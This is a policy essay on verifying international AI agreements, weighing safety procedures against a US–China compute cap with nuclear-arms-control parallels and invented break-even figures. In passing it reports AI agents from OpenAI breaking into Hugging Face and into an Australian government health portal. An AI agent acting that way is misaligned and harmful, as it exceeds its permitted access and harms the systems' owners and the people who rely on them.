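Some of the claims that Amodo hopes to make provable concern capability limits, and others concern safety procedures. Proof that certain chips are answering questions and not training would help to enforce a limit. Proof that the model running on certain chips passed agreed tests would help to enforce a safety procedure. The company says that some of its tools serve several rules while others serve just one, and it asks governments and AI companies which claims matter most. Engineers can't build the specialised tools until somebody answers, so a government that postpones the choice between procedures and limits can fund only the shared tools, such as taps and trusted clusters, in the meantime.

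People who would be inspected have asked for such tools too. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier," a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. According to Nolan (2026), the tools are for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary. By 2 August the statement had 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Willison 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had also endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

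The request doesn't commit anyone to a cap, which probably made it easier to sign. Signing is also a much smaller commitment than letting foreign inspectors attach devices to a company's network. Still, it matters that senior people on the prover's side want the equipment to exist. The companies in Nolan's headline are all American or, like DeepMind, American-owned, so the letter is weak evidence of whether Chinese developers would accept the same devices.

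### Procedures that leave nothing behind

Premise 3 is right for paper audits. An auditor who reads test records and interviews staff uses none of the equipment in the second table, except perhaps the whistleblower channel. Spending 40 inspector-weeks on such an audit at one company adds no taps on its network, doesn't improve the estimate of how many chips the country has, and leaves 40 fewer weeks for checking compute.

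Paper audits can't help enforce a compute cap, but they may help it last, because they help with the research restrictions that keep it from eroding. Of Scher's 28 ways to check such restrictions, 12 are aimed at organisations that have declared themselves, and only five involve monitoring how declared chips are used. The 12 include resident auditors, record-keeping and advance review of research plans. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and a resident AI auditor could read research plans as well as safety tests.

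For checks that fall between a paper audit and a universal testing duty, the details determine how much they help verify limits. For example, inspectors need a usage log to check a waiting period. A log supplied by the company is only paperwork, but one supplied by a network tap or power meter requires installing a device that a compute cap would need anyway. Similarly, inspectors can match the released model to the tested one using a company's certificate or a trusted cluster. A tap on the links out of a test environment would also have recorded traffic like that in the Hugging Face attack, but only as fingerprints, and someone would have had to request the underlying data.

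Whether to re-run safety training is harder to decide. It is the first procedural check to cut when engineers are short, but it needs a trusted cluster, which is also needed to check a cap on training runs. A government that intends to seek a cap within a few years could reasonably keep a small programme of re-runs as practice, without expecting them to catch much. A government with no such plan would gain little from them.

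Negotiators who want procedures to make later limits easier to check should therefore write the means of checking into the rule. A rule that only requires developers to report their test results builds nothing that inspectors can reuse. Requiring inspectors to match the tested weights to the served weights on a jointly secured computer costs more at the start and requires more trust, but it leaves both sides with a working trusted cluster and staff who know how to run it. A government might refuse this stronger rule for the same reasons it would refuse a cap, and then the procedures would not make limits easier to check.

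The talks between Washington and Beijing have stayed with the less demanding kind of measure. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), American officials wanted the November meeting to produce ways for the two countries to warn each other about safety problems and share test methods, while an emergency notification system they had discussed in September was not yet working. Shared test methods would make a later testing duty or capability ceiling easier to check, because evaluators on both sides would already know the tests, but they wouldn't put any monitoring devices in data centres.

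## What a weak agreement does to the chance of a strong one

Premise 1, that capacity is scarce but movable, is sounder for diplomats than it was for inspectors, because a diplomat who spends the summer on a testing rule can work on a compute cap in the autumn, while an inspector trained in biology can't switch to counting chips. Premise 4, that rivals would agree to limits if governments stopped spending diplomatic capacity on procedures, is harder to defend. The best evidence about it is the 2026 talks between the United States and China.

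### What governments spend on a deal

Leaders' attention changes faster than any other part of diplomatic capacity. When Trump met Xi Jinping, China's leader, in Beijing in May 2026, AI was surprisingly absent from their talks. Over the next few months, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and warnings about AI became much louder. By September, when Xi came to Washington, *AI, trade, Taiwan and climate* (2026) listed AI first among the things to watch. Events like these can create attention that planners could not have freed by dropping another subject.

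Leaders can also make room on an agenda when they want to. The United States, which hosts the G20 group of large economies this year, has cut the group's 16 working groups to four tracks, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026). Patrick reported that by July Washington was already hollowing out the agenda and treating the December summit as a setting for Trump and Xi's next meeting (*G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, 2026).

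Negotiators' time is scarcer, and they split it between AI and trade. In September the Chinese and US teams discussed AI during their consultations on economic and trade issues, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, works on the AI talks, tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods in each direction, Chinese purchases of American crops, and a trade truce that runs out on 10 January 2027. If the Americans stopped discussing how to test models, Bessent's team would most likely spend the time on tariffs, and would work on a compute cap only if somebody senior wanted one.

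Some of the work behind a modest agreement is also domestic and doesn't occupy diplomats. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before a channel for reporting AI incidents could work, both governments would need domestic systems that make large companies report serious incidents. Then they would have to agree on which incidents to pass on, and find technical staff to run the channel. Of these steps, only agreeing on which incidents to pass on needs negotiators.

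The other two parts are domestic support and concessions of access. Both are harder to count, and people disagree about whether a small agreement uses them up or adds to them.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites, and each visit was also an opportunity to spy. The two sides disagreed about other things too, including inspection procedures, but they never settled the number. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that required on-site inspections. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) tells this story as a warning to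 anyone designing an AI agreement.

Neither number came from a seismologist, Daley points out. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. An invented example shows how much room there was for judgement. Suppose that instruments record 30 unexplained tremors a year and that inspectors choose at random which to visit. If one of the 30 is a secret test, three visits have a 10 per cent chance of finding it and seven have 23 per cent. If five are secret tests, the chances of finding at least one are 43 and 76 per cent. (Real inspectors would go to the most suspicious tremors first and do better.)

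A government that feared a single test would have found both numbers too low. One that feared a series could have accepted three, because by the deterrence rule from the section on inspector effort, a 43 per cent chance of detection is enough if the cheat would lose about 1.3 times as much from exposure as it would gain from the tests. Both governments could have agreed on these figures and still disagreed about which danger mattered.

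Giving a rival access is risky because what it needs to see to judge compliance may also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a later war. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Daley summarises, use this to explain why arms control is so rare. The problem is worst where satellites and other outside means aren't enough to check compliance, and where permitted and forbidden work go on in the same building.

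AI data centres fit that description fairly well. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast missile silos, which are large and easy to recognise, with fermenters, which may hold beer, vaccine or a biological weapon. Daley puts AI clusters between the two. They are big and use a lot of power, but one cluster may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and the armed forces. To check whether a training run stayed under a cap, an inspector may ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and how heavily they were used. She could also learn from the answers how quickly the state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do military work.

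Inspecting safety procedures exposes different secrets from inspecting capability limits, and they are not always less sensitive. Re-running safety training shows a rival how a company trains its models, while a chip count confirms a number that foreign intelligence services may already roughly know. Governments find it easy to agree on procedures mainly when nobody will inspect them. Checking procedures properly may require as much access as checking a chip cap.

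Daley's main claim is that these difficulties make one another worse. A state that fears spying restricts what monitors can see. This leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the deal use to demand stricter checks, and those checks revive the fear of spying. Better analysis doesn't break the cycle and can leave fewer terms that both sides would accept. Software that can spot a forbidden training run in power data can also work out a laboratory's schedule from it, and a state has to allow for what its rival could later extract from stored records with new tools.

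Once a state has let a sealed recording device into a data centre to check one rule, though, using the same device to check a second rule may reveal little more. But each further question adds to what the rival can piece together, and a leak under a modest agreement would make further access much harder to negotiate. Daley wants devices and institutions that keep information about compliance separate from everything else, and that let the inspected state check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He thinks no one has yet shown that this can be built to work against a hostile state.

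He would also start with a weaker agreement than a cap, in which states would declare large training runs in advance and accept monitoring of them but could keep developing whatever they liked. That suits two rivals when neither can be sure that a lead would last. If a lead could become permanent, the state in front would only lose by declaring its training runs, and better monitoring would not change that.

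### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The September summit produced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue," named after the Trump administration's term for AI, and a communication channel for serious incidents. The White House didn't say which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two sides would tell each other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

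On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the next meeting to include an exchange of best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also warned his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the two countries. Of everything under discussion, the exchange came closest to a safety procedure, but it wouldn't oblige either country to test anything.

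After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said in an interview that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (quoted in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks includes the pledge, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry spoke only of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, and mentioned no specific limits on military systems (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

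In November 2024 Joe Biden, then the US president, agreed with Xi that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, by Bessent's account, the promise covers all major military operations, but neither side has gained any means of checking it. This is one small case of a weak agreement leading to a broader one that is no stronger. The newer agreement also took no inspectors away from other work, since it involves no inspections.

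The rivalry continued during these talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said that America "must stay ahead" and that its laboratories' lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump told a reporter that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations," but he ruled out any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value, according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*. Beijing has said less about pace. Chinese companies have ordered few of the American chips they are allowed to buy, which Bessent attributes to their effort to build their own. This suggests that China is not preparing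 to slow down.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. America leads, he argues, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. That makes a cap hard to design and hard to get both governments to accept. An equal cap would end the American lead, and a cap that preserved the lead would keep China in second place. Additional negotiators can help when two governments want a deal and can't find the wording, but they are much less useful when each expects to do better without one.

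Premise 4 therefore looks false for now, but it could become true. McGuire himself values the dialogue as a way to build confidence and help both governments understand the risks. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, who expected no breakthrough in November, told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for more. American politics could also shift. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her position is a minority one in Washington, but a bad enough accident could change that.

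Trump and Xi plan to meet again on 14 and 15 December, during the G20 summit at Trump's resort near Miami. They expect to discuss trade, AI regulation and Taiwan, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), with less than a month left in the trade truce and new Chinese export controls on robots due to start on 29 December. A compute cap would fit poorly with the summit's official themes, which include deregulation.

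### The quarrel over responsible scaling policies

In 2023, people who worried about AI had the same argument about companies instead of countries. A responsible scaling policy is a company's written promise to test its models as they grow, and to stop scaling up if the tests find a danger it can't yet handle. Anthropic had recently published the first. Many people on both sides of the dispute thought that a full stop would be the safest course in an ideal world, but they disagreed about whether to support a measure that fell so far short of one.

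Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, supported them. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) expected them to make effective regulation more likely by showing officials what was practical, giving companies experience with the necessary procedures and making serious precautions seem legitimate. He had mostly seen them discussed where the likely alternative was less action, and said he would have significant reservations if he thought they made regulation harder. His case therefore depended on a prediction about politics, a subject in which he said he was no expert.

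Holden Karnofsky, who later argued for Anthropic's retreat from its pledge, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that he would pause AI development at once if it were up to him, but he doubted that a large coalition would form around an immediate pause. He thought people who saw the danger as distant or small might still accept a pause under stated conditions, and campaigners could then argue about the conditions. He judged the risk that governments would treat company policies as sufficient to be fairly low. Where the public wanted strict rules, he expected politicians to treat the industry's own standards as a minimum. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

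Some supporters went further and argued that an early win might add to a campaigner's influence, rather than use up a fixed stock that should be saved for the important fight. They said American presidents who win votes in Congress tend to find the next vote easier. They also thought governments would find it easy to act once all but a few companies had adopted a standard.

The critics thought the policies were already doing damage. Leahy and Gabe, of the AI company Conjecture, wrote that people they lobbied had told them they were in the minority, because most safety experts seemed to believe there was an acceptable way to keep scaling. They complained that Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to present a moratorium as an extreme position. They thought every expert who praised the compromise more loudly than a moratorium made a moratorium harder to ask for. Other critics objected to the word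 "responsible" and to the assurance that later versions would be stricter, saying that aviation rules had become stricter over decades and after crashes.

Leahy and Gabe also accused their opponents of lying by not speaking openly, which was an unpopular charge. One reader replied that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15. Another suggested that loud calls for a stop might help the moderates by making the compromise look reasonable.

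The three years since haven't settled the matter. Supporters can point to the laws in California and New York that took up the idea. They can also argue that backing procedures didn't commit Amodei to racing, since he signed "Pacing the Frontier" and now wants the whole industry to slow down. But the summer's accidents and the speed at which models are improving may have changed his mind more than any policy did.

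Critics can point out that Anthropic dropped its promise to delay dangerous models when competitors caught up, and that the White House accord leaves companies to police themselves, which is close to what they feared in 2023. The state laws don't cap anything either. If the early policies built political support, legislators have so far used it to require more procedures. Karnofsky has since turned against specific commitments like Anthropic's, but not because they obstructed regulation.

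People kept calling for a stop while the company policies were in place. MIRI published its draft treaty in 2025, and Ansari's demand came a year later. There is no way to know what would have happened without the policies, and the federal government's hostility to regulation probably has little to do with them. The evidence is too weak to show whether the policies raised or lowered the chance of a limit, and any estimated range for their effect should include zero.

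The nuclear test ban is a longer case and no easier to interpret. Negotiations for a comprehensive treaty had already failed when the partial one was agreed in 1963, so the weak agreement didn't cause that failure. Afterwards the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground for more than a quarter of a century. The partial treaty ended most of the fallout, which had frightened the public most, and this probably reduced the pressure for a full ban. A comprehensive treaty didn't open for signature until 1996.

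### What a rival learns from a small promise

A weak agreement can also change the chance of a strong one by showing how the other side behaves. Keeping a promise is informative only if it requires giving something up and somebody can see whether the promise was kept. Nobody outside the Chinese command could tell whether its generals were keeping the Shenzhen pledge, so Washington would learn almost nothing from years of apparent compliance.

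The incident channel is more revealing, because a government that reports its own accident embarrasses itself. Victims also often notice a break-in without being told, as Australia did when an OpenAI agent got into a government health portal, so a government would sometimes know whether it should have received a call.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the Americans think there is a 50 per cent chance that Beijing would keep a compute cap. A government that would keep one reports 80 per cent of its serious incidents, and a government that wouldn't reports 40 per cent. When the Americans learn of an incident, a report from Beijing raises their estimate to 67 per cent, and the lack of one lowers it to 25. Reports arrive 60 per cent of the time, so the average estimate is still 50 (0.6 × 67 + 0.4 × 25 ≈ 50).

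The channel therefore creates no trust on average, but it can still affect whether the two countries sign a cap. If the Americans would sign only when their estimate is above 60 per cent, they would never sign without the channel, and with it they become willing 60 per cent of the time. If an estimate of 45 per cent would satisfy them, they would have signed anyway, and the channel can only give them a reason to walk away. Governments as suspicious as these two are more likely to be in the first situation. In that case, a small agreement that is burdensome to keep improves the odds of a large one, provided both sides make the awkward calls.

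### A break-even calculation

One comparison can combine all these effects. The figures are invented, and the values come from the example of 100 inspector-weeks. Procedures would remove a tenth of the risk, a value of 0.10, and have a 60 per cent chance of agreement. A compute cap has a value of 0.40, and its chance of agreement is r. The expected value of pursuing procedures is 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06.

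If a government can pursue only one of them, it should choose the cap when

**r × 0.40 > 0.06**

which means when r is above 15 per cent. If it can pursue both, procedures add 0.06 but may lower the cap's chance by some amount d. It should then drop procedures only when

**d × 0.40 > 0.06**

which means when they cost the cap more than 15 percentage points.

If the cap has only a 10 per cent chance, d can't exceed 10 points, so talks on procedures are worth pursuing even if they eliminate that chance entirely. The table gives the expected value of each strategy.

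| Chance of a cap if pursued alone | Cap only | Procedures only | Both, no effect on the cap | Both, cap loses up to 10 points | Both, cap loses up to 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 15% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Pursuing both procedures and a compute cap is worse than pursuing the cap alone only if the cap has a good chance of being agreed and procedures would greatly reduce that chance. Given the record of 2026, it is hard to put the chance of a US–China compute cap in the next couple of years above 15 per cent. Someone who puts it at 30 per cent has a substantive disagreement with advocates of procedures, and should name the mechanism by which procedures would lower that chance by more than 15 points.

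The threshold also depends on how procedures would harm the chance of a cap. Talks on procedures use negotiators' time whether or not they succeed, so any damage from crowding out counts in full. Complacency does harm only if an agreement is signed, because ministers can't use an agreement they don't have as an excuse for not pursuing a cap. If complacency were the only harm, the 60 per cent chance of agreement would apply to both the gain and the loss and cancel out. Signing would then have to lower the chance of a cap by 0.10 / 0.40, or 25 percentage points, before procedures did more harm than good. Crowding out looks small in 2026, since AI competes with tariffs for negotiators' time more than procedures compete with a cap. Complacency could be larger, and it is what Leahy and Gabe were worried about.

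A cap would also take longer to negotiate than a rule on testing. If the values describe ten years of evenly spread risk, and a cap would start three years after procedures could, it would cover seven of the ten years and be worth 0.28. A government that could pursue only one would then prefer the cap only if its chance of agreement were above 21 per cent. If most of the danger comes late in the decade, the delay matters less, but better algorithms will have weakened a fixed cap by then.

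The result depends most on how much risk procedures would remove. If perfect compliance would remove only one per cent, the expected value falls to 0.006 and both thresholds fall to 1.5. A cap with a two per cent chance would then be the better single target, and procedures would do harm overall if they lowered the chance of a cap by more than 1.5 points. The section on inspecting procedures gives no reason to value agreed, inspected testing that low. But Washington and Beijing have agreed only on a hotline with no threshold for using it, an intention to compare methods, and a military pledge that nobody can check. Together these might well remove one per cent of the risk or less. Because they are already agreed, their chance is 100 per cent instead of 60, so at one per cent they do harm overall if they lower the chance of a cap by more than 2.5 points. A president could lower it that much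 on his own by using the hotline as his reason for refusing anything stronger.

The chance of a cap can also change quickly, as the place of AI on the leaders' agenda did between May and September. If an accident raised that chance from five per cent to 30, the two governments would need methods they had already tried together. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, whose members spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used in the comprehensive test ban's monitoring system. He thinks that would be too slow for AI, and suggests short rounds of joint or parallel trials in which engineers measure what a monitoring system detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. Chip makers, cloud companies and laboratories could begin unofficially, before either government has a treaty position to defend.
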